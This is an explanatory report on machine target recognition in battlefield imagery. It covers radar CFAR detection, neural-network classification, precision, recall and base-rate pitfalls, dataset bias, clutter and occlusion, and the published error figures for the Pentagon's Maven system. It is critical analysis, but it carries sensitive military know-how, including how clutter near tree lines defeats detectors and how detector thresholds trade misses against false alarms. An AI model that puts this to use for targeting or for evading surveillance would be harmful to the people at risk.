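# Machine target recognition in battlefield imagery: error rates, dataset bias and human over-trust

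## How a recognition model finds and names a target

Automatic target recognition (ATR) is software that finds objects of military interest in sensor data and assigns them to classes. The data is mostly imagery: drone video, photographs from aircraft and satellites, and pictures built from radar echoes. Current ATR systems use a recognition model, a neural network that engineers have trained on example images. The model proposes targets and their classes, and a human reviewer usually accepts or rejects each proposal before anyone acts on it. Armed forces want such software because they collect more imagery than their analysts can look at. Masarik, Kreucher and colleagues (2022), in *End-to-End ATR Leveraging Deep Learning*, gave that as their reason for automating the reading of radar images, which trained specialists have traditionally done by eye.

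The US military's Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform, shows how a recognition model's output is used. In *Building the Tech Coalition*, Probasco (2024) studied how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed the system. She describes it as collecting sensor data from many sources, running computer vision on that data to help soldiers find and choose targets, and then sending strike requests up the chain of command for approval.

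### Four meanings of "recognising a target"

Detection means finding that the image contains an object that is not part of the background. Classification puts the object in a broad class, such as tracked vehicles. Identification names the type, such as the T-72, a Soviet-designed tank. Each level requires more detail in the image. A bright blob can be enough for detection, while telling one tank from another may depend on the shape of a turret that covers only a few pixels. A system can therefore be good at detection and poor at identification, so an accuracy figure means little unless the reader knows which level it measures.

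Researchers use these words loosely. In machine-learning papers, "classification" means any choice from a list, including the choice between a T-72 and nine other vehicle types, which this report calls identification. Some researchers also use the term ATR only for this last step, as Masarik and colleagues point out, and run it on small cut-outs that already contain a vehicle. Scores from such studies don't count the vehicles that the full system would have missed or the rocks it would have mistaken for vehicles.

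Forces must also judge whether they may attack the object. No image classifier makes this judgment, because most of what it depends on is not in the image. A correctly identified T-72 may belong to an ally or be abandoned, its crew may be surrendering, or a family may be in the house beside it. Even a lawful strike can be a bad idea. An opinion article in War on the Rocks, an online magazine on defence and strategy, explains that under British targeting doctrine, a legal adviser says whether forces could strike under international law and a policy adviser says whether they should. The article gives the example of a commander whom intelligence has positively identified and whom forces may lawfully strike, but who is in secret talks about a ceasefire.

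The exercises in which the 18th Airborne Corps refined Maven follow the same order. Probasco lists the steps as finding potential targets, identifying and locating them, filtering out unlawful ones, setting priorities, assigning targets to firing units, and firing. Recognition models handle the early steps. The word "target" partly obscures this, because engineers use it for any object on the model's list of classes, while lawyers use it for an object that forces are allowed to attack.

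### Visible light, heat and radar

An ordinary camera records reflected light. Its colour pictures have the most detail and anyone can read them, but they show little or nothing at night, through cloud or smoke, or in deep shadow.

A thermal infrared camera records the heat that surfaces give off, so it works in the dark, and a vehicle with a warm engine stands out against cool ground. It shows objects poorly when they are close in temperature to their surroundings. A tank that has stood cold for hours can be hard to distinguish from the ground around it, and around dawn and dusk the metal and the ground may briefly be the same temperature. Painted markings are mostly invisible in thermal images, and thick cloud blocks this camera too.

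Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) builds an image of the ground from echoes collected along a flight path. It sends out its own microwaves, so it works day or night and in all weather, but the image does not look like a photograph. Masarik and colleagues list the difficulties: a grainy noise called speckle covers the image; the resolution is typically much lower than a camera's; and an object's appearance changes with the direction of the radar, because parts of a vehicle cast shadows on the ground and on each other. In the data they used, one pixel covers about a foot of ground, so a seven-metre tank hull is roughly 23 pixels long.

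The choice of sensor also affects how well a human reviewer can check the model's output. A reviewer with no special training can see whether a box in a daylight drone photograph is around a tank or a tractor, but has little basis for judging the same box on a SAR image.

### One image, step by step

Militaries do not publish the inner workings of the systems they use in war, but Masarik and colleagues describe their own system in full. They regard its basic sequence of steps (detect, characterise, classify, output) as common to all automatic target recognition (ATR), though some designs merge steps.

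The system starts with a whole SAR scene, which may show square kilometres of ground with a handful of vehicles on it. Running a large neural network over every position would be slow, so a simple statistical test first picks out candidate regions. For each pixel the software takes a small window about the size of the smallest target and a ring of background around it, far enough out to miss the target itself. It then computes

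T = (average echo power in the window) / (average echo power in the ring)

and marks the spot if T is greater than a cut-off γ. To set γ, the engineers first choose a false-alarm probability that they can live with, meaning the chance that plain background crosses the cut-off. They treat background pixels as random echoes, derive how T would then vary (it follows an F-distribution, with a correction because neighbouring pixels resemble each other), and read off the value that background exceeds with the chosen probability. Since T compares each spot with its own surroundings, the same γ serves for bright scrub and for a dark road, hence the method's name, constant false alarm rate detection. Constant does not mean small. At a chance of one in a million per pixel, a scene of 100 million pixels still yields about a hundred background pixels above the cut-off, and that is if the statistical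 model fits the ground.

The software runs this test twice because a bright vehicle inside a neighbour's ring raises the apparent background and can hide the neighbour. The second pass excludes whatever the first pass marked from the background estimate.

This test finds only unusually bright spots. In one example scene, an open field with four vehicles and a group of trees, it marked the vehicles and five places in the trees. Everything in a scene other than the target, such as trees, rocks and fences, is called clutter. A detection where no target of the stated class exists is a false alarm.

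The next stage has to tell vehicles from clutter. The software cuts a square of 128 by 128 pixels around each candidate, keeps only the brightest pixels (400 in the published example), and rescales them to run from 0 to 1. This preserves the object's outline but removes absolute brightness, which varies with the sensor and the terrain. The square then goes into a convolutional neural network, which slides small grids of numbers, called filters, across the image and records how strongly each patch matches each filter. Each later layer does the same to the previous layer's results, so early filters can respond to edges and bright corners and later ones to whole arrangements of them. The network learns these patterns, called features, during training rather than having engineers specify them. This network has four such layers and about 3.5 million adjustable numbers, and it outputs the probability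 that the square contains a target. In the example scene, it kept all the vehicles and rejected the five patches of trees, but a single scene illustrates the method and is not enough to estimate its error rate.

Another network estimates which way the vehicle points. The researchers found it unrealistic to narrow the estimate beyond two opposite directions, because a vehicle's two ends look too much alike in radar. The naming stage then compares the square with what it has learned of each vehicle type, using the angle to favour patterns from similar viewpoints.

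A naming stage of this kind typically gives a list of class scores, say 0.81 for a T-72, 0.12 for another tank and the remainder spread over the other classes. The system shows a detection if its score is above a threshold and drops it otherwise. People set the threshold and can change it without retraining the model. If they lower it from 0.9 to 0.6, the T-72 with 0.81 appears on the screen, along with any clutter that scored between the two values.

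The analyst receives an image with a box drawn on it, a label and often a score. According to Probasco, Maven's software highlights images for intelligence analysts to review, then helps pass the work to the people who choose targets, to the firing units, and back to analysts who examine the damage. Reviewers can reject a false alarm on the screen, but nothing alerts them to a vehicle that the system dropped, so they would have to search the raw image to find it. They also see the image with the system's answer already marked, which can lead to automation bias, the tendency to rely on automated advice more than its reliability warrants.

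### Training images and test images

The 3.5 million numbers start out random or nearly so. In supervised training, people first label a large set of images, here with 1 for "target" and 0 for "clutter". The network produces a probability p for an image with the label y, and a formula measures how wrong it was:

loss = −y log p − (1 − y) log(1 − p)

For an image that does show a target, a p of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1 and a p of 0.1 gives a loss of about 2.3, so confident mistakes are penalized heavily. The training program shifts every adjustable number slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this over the whole training set many times. Using any pattern that correlates with the label will lower the loss, even if the pattern has nothing to do with the vehicle.

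Labelled military images are scarce, especially radar images of an opponent's equipment, so Masarik and colleagues simulated radar echoes from computer-aided design models of vehicles and combined these artificial targets with real recordings of clutter. They also shifted the targets randomly within the squares so that the network could handle off-centre vehicles.

A network with millions of adjustable numbers can fit even the incidental details of its training images, so its score on those images does not predict how well it will do on new ones. Engineers therefore keep a separate set of test images out of training and report the score on those. That score predicts battlefield performance only to the extent that the test images resemble what the system will encounter there.

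The most widely used public collection of SAR vehicle images, MSTAR (Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition), is normally split in a way that satisfies the formal rule but tests very little. It contains ten types of military vehicle, which an aircraft recorded from several angles. The usual experiment trains on images from an elevation of about 17 degrees and tests on images from about 15 degrees. The two sets share no images, but the T-72 in both is the same tank on the same patch of ground, recorded by the same radar on its next pass. Masarik and colleagues conclude that nearly any reasonable method should get above 99 per cent on this test, and that the literature as a whole exaggerates how well its algorithms perform. A more informative test would use another tank of the same type, in another place, with another sensor.

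### Maven in late 2026

Maven began in 2017, when Robert Work, the US deputy defence secretary, set up a team to bring machine learning into military operations. The 18th Airborne Corps later built its version with at least 21 private software and AI companies, by Probasco's count, and users can choose which algorithms to run on their data. Maven is thus a platform that can run recognition models from different suppliers, so it makes little sense to speak of a single Maven error rate. Probasco also reports that a targeting cell of about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a 2003 Iraq war cell with more than 2,000 staff, and that army leaders hoped to reach a thousand targeting decisions in an hour. If 20 people split that work evenly, each would have 72 seconds per decision.

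Use of the Maven Smart System has grown quickly since the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, in what the US military calls Operation Epic Fury. At a conference, a Pentagon official put the number of users at over 100,000 in September, up from about 50,000 in January (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). Cameron Stanley, the department's chief digital and AI officer, said at the same conference that Maven had helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, about 340 a day. A March memo ordered the Pentagon to make Maven a programme of record, with an established place in the budget, by the end of the fiscal year. On 1 October a new licence opened the system to every level of the Marine Corps (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). Poland has bought it for all its armed forces under the name Saturn (TechRadar,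 *Poland is bringing Palantir into every military branch*).

The strike counts come from officials who favour the system, and they measure output rather than how many detections were right. Not all of the 100,000 users review imagery. ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley* (2026) describes a platform that now also handles supply chains, force readiness and budgeting data, so many account holders may never see a box around a vehicle. The Vanguard USA's *Marine Corps expands Maven Smart System to all echelons* relays a description in which object detection in drone video and satellite imagery is one input among several, alongside troop records and logistics.

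Maven also includes a different kind of software, language models, which take in and generate text. Some of their uses are unrelated to targets. *Transcom built about 33 AI apps in Iran war, official says* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) reports that during the war the US command for military transport built tools in Maven that summarised diplomatic cables and the previous day's cargo movements. Unnamed sources told the BBC that analysts use Maven to organise satellite imagery and drone footage, and that this data then went into Claude, Anthropic's language model, and other such models for tasks that included identifying potential military targets (MyJoyOnline, *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*). The sources did not say whether the language models received the images themselves or only labels, places and times that other software had extracted from them,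 so it is hard to tell from outside where the recognition software's role ends and the language models' role begins.

The language models that Maven runs changed during 2026. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February, after the company refused to lift its limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, and in early October the department said that it had stopped using Anthropic's products. Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, named models from xAI, OpenAI, Google and Nvidia as the replacements, as Clubic's *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic* reports. He also said that the change had no operational impact. Stan (2026), in *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*, attributes this claim to him alone, and his company has a strong interest in making it. Replacing the language model does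 not retrain the network that draws a box around a vehicle in a radar image. That network has its own training data and its own errors, and if it labels a tractor as a tank, the wrong label can end up in the written brief whichever language model composes it.

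## Error rates and what they leave out

A recognition model can label a tractor as a tank or overlook a tank. These errors have different consequences, and settings that reduce one usually increase the other. An overall figure such as "80 per cent accurate" does not show how often the system makes each error.

### Four outcomes and the rates that count them

Take a model that has to find the tanks among a number of vehicles. If it flags a tank, that is a hit, and if it passes over a tank, that is a miss. Flagging any other vehicle is a false alarm, and leaving it unflagged is a correct rejection. The usual error measures are ratios of these four counts:

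recall = hits / (hits + misses)

precision = hits / (hits + false alarms)

false-positive rate = false alarms / (false alarms + correct rejections)

Recall is the share of real tanks that the model finds. Precision is the share of its flags that are right. The false-positive rate is the share of non-tanks that it flags as tanks. Accuracy, strictly, is the share of all vehicles that it classifies correctly, but people often use the word loosely for any of these measures.

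Error rates also depend on what evaluators count as a hit. *Review of current aided/automatic target acquisition technology for military target acquisition tasks* (Ratches, 2011) describes the US Army's method. Evaluators record where the real targets are in each test image and allow a margin of error around each one. They count a detection inside the margin as a hit and any other detection as a false alarm. The size of the margin therefore affects the score, and a detection can count as a hit even if its coordinates are some metres off.

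The false-positive rate requires a count of correct rejections. This is easy to obtain when the test consists of 10,000 cut-out pictures of vehicles, but a scene of open ground has no definite number of non-targets to reject. Evaluators therefore count false alarms per unit of area. According to Ratches, they normally use false alarms per square kilometre for airborne sensors and per square degree of view for ground sensors, because the view from the ground extends to the horizon.

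For identification, where the model names the type of target, evaluators use a confusion matrix, a table with the true types down one side and the model's labels along the other. It shows, for example, how many T-72s the model labeled as trucks. A single identification rate adds up only the correct cells, so it leaves out which types the model confused.

### Moving the threshold

Suppose that a model searches two square kilometres of ground with four tanks on it and finds seven candidates. The tanks score 0.95, 0.90, 0.70 and 0.30, a tractor scores 0.80, a rock 0.55 and a shed 0.40. These figures are invented, as are the counts that follow from them at three settings of the threshold:

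| Threshold | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Recall | Precision | False alarms per km² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 50% | 100% | 0 |
| 0.60 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 75% | 75% | 0.5 |
| 0.25 | 4 | 0 | 3 | 100% | 57% | 1.5 |

All three rows describe the same model, so its supplier could truthfully advertise either perfect precision or perfect recall by leaving out the other figure.

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows this trade-off at every possible threshold. Ratches explains that evaluators draw it by sorting the detections by confidence and working down from the highest. Each hit moves the curve up and each false alarm moves it right, so a better model's curve rises higher before it moves right. The military buyer picks a threshold by comparing the curve with the weapon system's requirements. Ratches warns that a curve applies only to one combination of algorithm,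 training images, test images and scene. A change in the background or the target's condition can produce a different curve.

Machine-learning researchers often condense the same ranked list into one number, average precision. They go down the list, note the precision each time a real target turns up, and take the mean over all the real targets, counting zero for any that the model never finds. In the example the four values are 1/1, 2/2, 3/4 and 4/7, so average precision is about 0.83, which does not mean that 83 per cent of the flags are right. Average precision is convenient for comparing models because it does not depend on the choice of threshold. That also limits its use to a commander, who has to work at one threshold and wants to know how many false alarms to expect there.

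The choice of test images can also affect one measure and not another. Ratches reports that a target recognition algorithm detected about as many targets in simulated scenes as in real ones, but its false-alarm rate was very different. The suggested explanation is that artificial backgrounds contain different look-alikes from real ones. A test on such images could give a fair estimate of recall but a badly wrong estimate of how many false alarms analysts would face.

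### Fifty tanks among 10,000 vehicles

Even a low false-positive rate can leave most flags wrong if targets are rare. The following figures are also invented. An area contains 10,000 vehicles, of which 50 are tanks. The model has a recall of 90 per cent and a false-positive rate of 2 per cent. It flags 0.90 × 50 = 45 tanks and 0.02 × 9,950 = 199 other vehicles:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
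|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Other vehicles | 199 | 9,751 | 9,950 |
| All vehicles | 244 | 9,756 | 10,000 |

Precision is 45 / 244, or about 18 per cent, so before review more than four flags in five are on something other than a tank. Accuracy, the share of all vehicles classified correctly, is still 98 per cent because the model leaves thousands of cars and lorries unflagged. A model that never flagged anything would have a higher accuracy, 99.5 per cent.

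It is tempting to conclude from a false-positive rate of 2 per cent that a flagged vehicle has a 98 per cent chance of being a tank. This mistake, the base-rate fallacy, swaps two different probabilities. The 2 per cent is the chance that a vehicle gets a flag given that it is not a tank. What the person looking at the screen needs is the chance that a vehicle is not a tank given that it has a flag, and that depends on how common tanks are. With r for recall, f for the false-positive rate and b for the share of tanks among all vehicles (the base rate),

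precision = rb / (rb + f(1 − b))

If engineers test this model on a set in which half the vehicles are tanks, b is 0.5 and precision is about 98 per cent. In the area above, b is 0.005 and precision is 18 per cent, although the model and the appearance of the vehicles are the same. To reach 90 per cent precision in that area with the same recall, the model would have to raise no more than five false alarms. Its false-positive rate would then be about 0.05 per cent, one-fortieth of its current rate.

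Lowering the threshold to catch the last few tanks adds many false alarms under these conditions. If it raises recall to 98 per cent and the false-positive rate to 10 per cent, the model finds 49 tanks instead of 45 but flags 995 other vehicles instead of 199.

The example is less favourable than some real searches, because armed forces do not usually look for tanks in random traffic. If other intelligence narrows the search to a district where the 50 tanks are among 200 vehicles, the original model flags 45 tanks and only 3 other vehicles, so about 94 per cent of its flags are right. Knowing where to look can improve precision as much as a much better model would. A unit that trusts its software at the front line will therefore find it far less reliable when searching a city. The example is too favourable in another respect, because it spreads false alarms evenly over all other vehicles.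 Real false alarms would tend to fall on whatever most resembles a tank, such as a tracked excavator, so an area with many of those would produce more false alarms.

### The published figures for Maven

In December 2017, the Maven team tried its first algorithms on live video from ScanEagle, a small surveillance drone, at an undisclosed site in the Middle East. According to Government Executive's *The Pentagon’s New Artificial Intelligence Is Already Hunting Terrorists* (2017), the computer correctly identified people, cars and types of building about 60 per cent of the time after a few days, and around 80 per cent after just over a week and several software updates. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*, which credits the news site Defense One, repeats the 80 per cent figure but omits the earlier 60 per cent.

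"Correctly 80 per cent of the time" could mean recall, precision, or the share of detected objects that got the right label. Government Executive does not specify which, and it gives no number of objects, count of false alarms or breakdown by class. The missing breakdown matters because buildings are large and don't move, so a pooled figure may overstate how well the model recognises people. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who oversaw the project, said that the site differed from the training footage, for example with more scrub, fewer buildings or unfamiliar animals, and that this was why the first five days of refinement were so important. The 80 per cent therefore describes a model that engineers had just adjusted to one place. For a unit about to take the software somewhere new, the 60 per cent was probably the better guide.

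In video, error rates also depend on whether evaluators count frames or objects. Katrina Manson, the Bloomberg reporter who wrote the 2026 book *Project Maven*, told Hendrix (2026, *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*) about another early deployment, in Somalia. The algorithms picked up everything, and because they judged each frame separately, their markings flickered on and off. Analysts soon stopped using them. If a car stays on screen for ten seconds at 30 frames a second, and a model finds it in 240 of the 300 frames, the model's recall is 80 per cent by frame and 100 per cent by car.

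Kraus (2026) reports in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of Manson's book, that Maven's detections in this early period were wrong more than half the time, which sounds like a precision below 50 per cent. This figure comes from a different theatre than the 80 per cent, but both could be true even if they came from the same day. A model that found 80 of 100 vehicles and raised 100 false alarms would have a recall of 80 per cent and a precision of 44 per cent. A model with low precision can still be useful. Kraus also describes a live raid in which an algorithm detected someone hiding in the bushes whom none of the human screeners had seen.

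Two accounts from the time relay Bloomberg's figures comparing Maven with soldiers. York (2024), in the Kyiv Independent article *NYT*, writes that soldiers correctly identify a tank 84 per cent of the time, while Maven is closer to 60 per cent, falling to 30 per cent in snow. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting* gives the same 84 and 60 per cent as test results, but for identifying "objects" rather than tanks, and does not mention snow. It adds that the training data emphasised deserts and that the success rate drops in other environments.

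The wording in York suggests recall, or an identification rate for vehicles that the system had already found. Neither account gives the number of images, the share of them that contained tanks, or how many other vehicles the soldiers and the software wrongly called tanks. The comparison is incomplete without that last number, because a model that called every vehicle a tank would identify 100 per cent of the tanks correctly. Engineers could probably have raised Maven's 60 per cent by lowering its threshold, but this would have produced more false alarms. A fair comparison would hold the false-alarm rate equal for both sides and report how long each side took.

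The figure for snow is plausibly low because the models had not been adapted to it. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson recalls that in February 2022 they were not adapted to Ukraine, snow or tanks, and that the Americans gathered more satellite images and had companies retrain the algorithms overnight. The 60 and 30 per cent figures are also not a reliable guide to Maven's error rates today, because engineers have had years to retrain or replace those models.

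Two more figures come from writing about Manson's book, and both are less secure. *Point, click, destroy*, a review, reports that models with success rates of 70 per cent in Afghanistan dropped to 30 per cent in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty ground. "Success rate" is as vague as the word "correctly" used in 2017. A personal website, *The world this wiki*, says Maven made about ten incorrect detections per square kilometre long after its deployment in Ukraine. This would be the most useful figure of all because planners could use it to estimate analysts' workload. A search of 100 square kilometres would produce about 1,000 wrong detections. But a personal website is weak support, and the number would need checking against the book.

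Public statements from 2025 and 2026 are mostly about speed and volume. The US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) took over Maven's imagery work in 2023. MeriTalk's *NGA Expands Maven AI System in Year of AI, Whitworth Says* (2025) reports a May 2025 speech in which the agency's director gave the number of users and said that one unit had cut the time from intelligence to engagement from hours to minutes. He also said that the agency had accredited two models, one of them Maven's own, under a scheme with formal criteria for accuracy and reliability, but the article gives no results from those assessments. NGA's undated official page, *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*, lists model accuracy that will "meet or exceed human" performance among the objectives Maven has helped with. It gives no figure, and it is unclear whether the models have reached that level.

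Some of the percentages quoted do not measure recognition. In The Cipher Brief's *Leveraging AI in No Fail Mission for U.S. Intelligence*, an interview about NGA's work, the speaker says that latency, the delay before detections come out, had improved by 80 per cent in a year. A reader who half-remembers the 80 per cent from 2017 could easily mistake this for an accuracy figure. Aviation Week's *Autonomy Software Key To Restoring Precision To Munitions* reports a claim by the president of Shield AI, which makes autonomy software for drones and munitions, that munitions with its software strike targets at a rate of 75 per cent or higher in real conflicts. This is a seller's claim, and a strike rate depends on navigation, jamming and the weapon's reliability as well as recognition. Manson told Bateman that recognition software on board US drones had not been successful, and that algorithms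 trained on images of Chinese ships could "sometimes" recognise a Chinese destroyer.

Secrecy explains much of this vagueness. Ratches wrote in 2011 that nobody could give precise performance data in an unclassified forum, and Kraus notes that Maven has been exempt from reporters' freedom-of-information requests for years. The military has a real reason for this, since an opponent could use a table of error rates by terrain and weather to decide where to hide. But it also prevents outsiders from checking any claim that the software has become good enough.

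### Which error costs more

Recall and precision count errors without regard to their consequences. A confusion matrix records one error when a model labels a T-72 tank as a T-80, and one when it labels a bus as a missile launcher. The first error may change nothing, because a force at war with the tank's owner would attack either type, but the second can get the bus's passengers killed. Raising the confidence threshold until the false alarms disappear is not safe either, because the model may then miss a launcher that later fires at a town.

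Decision theory offers a simple rule for setting the threshold, if the model's scores are accurate probabilities. Let p be the probability that the object is a launcher, M the cost of missing a launcher and F the cost of a false alarm. Flagging the object is worthwhile when pM is greater than (1 − p)F, which means when

p > F / (F + M)

If a false alarm takes an analyst half a minute to check, and a commander considers missing a launcher at least 20 times as bad as that, the system should flag anything with a probability above about 5 per cent. If a flag leads to a strike with little further checking, and the commander considers hitting a bus 20 times as bad as missing a launcher, the threshold should be about 95 per cent. The same model therefore needs different thresholds depending on how much checking takes place between a flag and a strike. Testing the model cannot determine how bad a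 miss or a false alarm would be. Whoever sets a unit's threshold makes that judgment, perhaps without noticing, and in doing so decides whose lives to put at risk and how much risk is acceptable.

The harm from false alarms also builds up. Ratches points out that operators spend time examining each one, and that in ground combat there can be so many that operators switch the system off, which reduces its recall to zero. Firing at a false target also reveals the shooter's position.

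The acceptable error rate also depends on the place, for the same reason. Manson told Bateman that people expect a much higher appetite for risk in a naval war in the Pacific than on land, especially in a city. She has heard the argument that once commercial ships have had time to leave a stretch of sea, everything left is essentially hostile, so an algorithm that can tell only that something is there may be good enough. The weak point is the assumption that the civilians have left. If a model only has to find vessels, a fishing boat that stayed behind would count as a correct detection, and so would one of the force's own ships.

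Something similar may have happened on land. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), which draws on Manson's book for Maven's role, describes the 2019 US raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the Syrian village of Barisha. Maven detected a vehicle that the American observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. Two men died and a third, Barakat, lost an arm. He said they were labourers on their way home from an olive press, and the US military rejected his claim of harm. If he is right, the strike hit the wrong people, but recall and precision would not count this as an error because Maven correctly detected a vehicle.

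## Clutter and why it produces false alarms and misses

Clutter is everything in a scene other than the target, so it depends on what the model is looking for. Ratches points out that the scenery that confuses a search for vehicles differs from what confuses a search for people. In a thermal image, a fence post may look like a standing person but is unlikely to look like a lorry. Ratches calls a reliable measure of clutter one of the field's greatest unmet challenges. His review reports useful results in low to medium clutter, but he concedes that these levels are subjective. A supplier's claim to have tested in heavy clutter also rests on a subjective judgement.

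Sensor noise differs from clutter because it comes from the sensor rather than the scene. It can raise an empty pixel above the detection threshold or hide a faint target. Averaging several frames reduces noise because it changes from one frame to the next, but doesn't remove clutter such as a boulder, which appears in every frame.

A confuser is clutter that looks enough like a target to cause a false alarm, such as a combine harvester in a search for tanks. Occlusion occurs when something between the sensor and the target blocks part of the view. It causes a miss, or a wrong identification if the hidden part was the turret. One tree can cause both a false alarm and a miss if its branches cover a vehicle and the model marks its trunk as a target. Radar places echoes by their distance from the antenna, so the top of a tree behind a vehicle can land on the same pixels as the vehicle. Liu,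 Li and colleagues (2025), in *ATRNet-STAR*, found this effect, called layover, among trees in their radar images. *YOLOatr* (2025), a paper on thermal target detection, notes that much of the occlusion in war is deliberate.

Clutter causes more errors when the target is small in the image. If a thermal camera has 640 pixels across a view five degrees wide, each pixel covers about 55 cm at 4 km. A tank hull seven metres long and 2.3 metres high, seen from the side, then fills roughly 13 pixels by 4. At 8 km it fills about 6 by 2, and a bush three or four metres wide hides half of it. According to Ratches, recognition is somewhat easier from the air, because ground clutter looks less like a vehicle from above and the aircraft's known altitude lets the software estimate how large a target should appear.

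### A threshold that follows the background

Radar engineers dealt with clutter long before they had neural networks. Their standard method is the constant false alarm rate (CFAR) test, which is also the first stage of Masarik and colleagues' system. The simplest version, cell-averaging CFAR, reports a detection if the echo power in the tested cell exceeds α times the average power in N nearby reference cells.

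To choose α, engineers need a model of the clutter. The usual one is that its power varies from cell to cell with an exponential distribution, which suits ground such as grass, where many small reflectors contribute to each cell. If the mean clutter power is μ, a background cell exceeds a level t with probability e^(−t/μ). For a reference average A, the chance of a false alarm is then e^(−αA/μ). But A is itself random, because it comes from only N cells. Averaging over all its possible values gives each independent reference cell a factor of 1/(1 + α/N), so the false-alarm probability is

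P = (1 + α/N)^(−N)

Solving for the multiplier gives the form found in *A Point Cloud Enhancement Method for 4D mmWave Radar Imagery* (2024):

α = N(P^(−1/N) − 1)

The clutter's mean power μ cancels out, so the same α works on any uniform ground. *An Introduction to Radar Sliding Window Detectors* (2017) treats this independence from clutter power as the defining property of a CFAR detector.

For N = 16 and P = 0.0001, α is about 12.5. If the engineers knew μ exactly, a multiplier of 9.2 would be enough. The threshold has to be higher because the background is estimated from 16 cells, and the detector misses more targets as a result. A vehicle whose echo is on average 20 times as strong as the clutter, and fluctuates in the same way, crosses the threshold 54 per cent of the time, compared with 63 per cent when the background is known.

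The derivation assumes that the tested cell and the reference cells show the same kind of ground. Suppose instead that the clutter in the tested cell is on average twice as bright. In the false-alarm formula, which *CFAR based NOMP for Line Spectral Estimation and Detection* (2022) also gives, α/2 then replaces α:

P = (1 + 12.5/32)^(−16) ≈ 0.005

That is some fifty times the design value. A million such cells would produce about 5,200 false alarms instead of 100.

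Mismatches of this kind occur wherever two types of ground meet. Suppose a wood returns ten times as much power as the field beside it, and the border splits the reference cells evenly. For a cell of trees just inside the wood, the dark field lowers the average, and the false-alarm probability rises to about 0.0055, or one in 180. For the vehicle in the example, parked in the field just outside, the bright wood raises the average, and the chance of detection falls from 54 per cent to 5. A crew that wants to hide would probably park near the tree line anyway.

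Engineers have modified the detector to cope with edges, but the modifications have drawbacks. *Target detection in synthetic aperture radar imagery* (2018), a survey, rates the plain average as optimal in uniform clutter and vulnerable in mixed clutter. One variant averages each side of the tested cell separately and uses the larger value. This suppresses false alarms in the trees but makes the vehicle in the field even harder to detect. Using the smaller value makes the vehicle easier to detect, but the false alarms return. Towns are harder still because the corner between a wall and a road can reflect radar very strongly, and a ring of reference cells may include roofs, tarmac and gardens, so the exponential model itself fits badly.

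### Neural networks in woods and towns

A neural network can use shape as well as brightness, but one that performs well in open ground can still fail badly among trees and buildings. Liu and colleagues tested this with radar images of 40 types of civilian vehicle, recorded from a drone in five kinds of scene. In the baseline test they split all the images at random, so training and testing covered the same scenes. In the harder test they trained on images from sandstone and bare soil and tested on images from a city, a factory and a wood.

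SARATR-X, the most accurate network in the baseline test, named 96.4 per cent of the vehicles correctly. In the cluttered scenes its accuracy was 19.5 per cent overall and 2.7 per cent in the wood, where guessing among 40 types would give 2.5 per cent. HDANet, the most accurate network in the cluttered scenes, fell from 89.1 to 33.6 per cent. It also learns to separate the vehicle's outline from the background, which may be why its accuracy fell less. Scores also dropped when the networks had to find the vehicles as well as name them. The best detector's mean average precision (average precision averaged over the vehicle types) was 95.5 per cent in the baseline test, and no detector exceeded 37.2 per cent in the cluttered scenes.

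These drops cannot be attributed to clutter alone, because the harder test also used fewer than a third as many training images and backgrounds that were new to the networks. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (2026) treats background interference as an explanation that Liu and colleagues suggested, and tests vehicles and backgrounds separately because a model may have learned the clutter instead of the vehicle. The drops still show that a high score in open country is very weak evidence of how well a network will perform in a wood.

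A detector can perform differently on two similar cluttered scenes. *SANet* (2026) introduces a network for finding small targets in infrared images and compares it with competitors on example scenes. One competitor, UIUNet, raised no false alarms in a complex scene where most of the others did, but raised many in a similar scene. The examples are too few to rank the competitors and were chosen to present a rival network, but they suggest that one demonstration is not enough to judge a detector.

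### Partial cover, bad weather and darkness

The way cover is distributed over a vehicle matters more than how much of the vehicle it hides. Van Woerden, Burghouts and colleagues (2025), in *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification*, collected about 50 photographs of each of 18 military vehicle types and painted grey over a rising share of each test image. They tested versions of CLIP, a type of model that learns from captioned internet images and can match a picture to a written name without further training. One version named 81 per cent of the vehicles correctly in clean images. Its accuracy fell by 21.6 percentage points when vertical bars covered around 80 per cent of the picture, and by 60.2 points when rain streaks covered the same amount. The bars leave whole pieces of the vehicle in view, while the fine streaks break up every piece. Scattered leaves may act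 more like the streaks, though the study did not test real foliage.

Retraining on the 18 vehicles raised accuracy on clean images but could lower it on images with simulated snow. One CLIP version scored 55.6 per cent without extra training. Retraining only its final layer raised this to 84.0 per cent (the paper's abstract gives 88.0), but with snow over 30 per cent of the image the retrained model scored 43.1 per cent, compared with 49.1 per cent for the original model. Retraining the whole network raised accuracy on clean images to 93.3 per cent, and the resulting model did at least as well as the original at every level of snow. The tests used only about 30 images per vehicle type, and every image contained a vehicle, so they could not measure false alarms.

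Vinaykumar and Kamasani (2026), in *AegisBench*, measured both errors in drone images of people, with search and rescue in mind. They retrained three standard detectors on clear images, fixed each threshold on clear images too, and then degraded the test images with physical models of smoke, dust, rain and other conditions. Fixing the threshold in advance is realistic, since a crew can't retune it for weather that it has not yet met. The table gives recall at the strongest setting on one of their two image collections, which shows 1,097 people:

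| Condition | Faster R-CNN | RT-DETR | YOLOv11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 87.9% | 88.8% | 89.1% |
| Rain | 77.8% | 84.0% | 85.5% |
| Glare off water | 62.9% | 64.6% | 66.6% |
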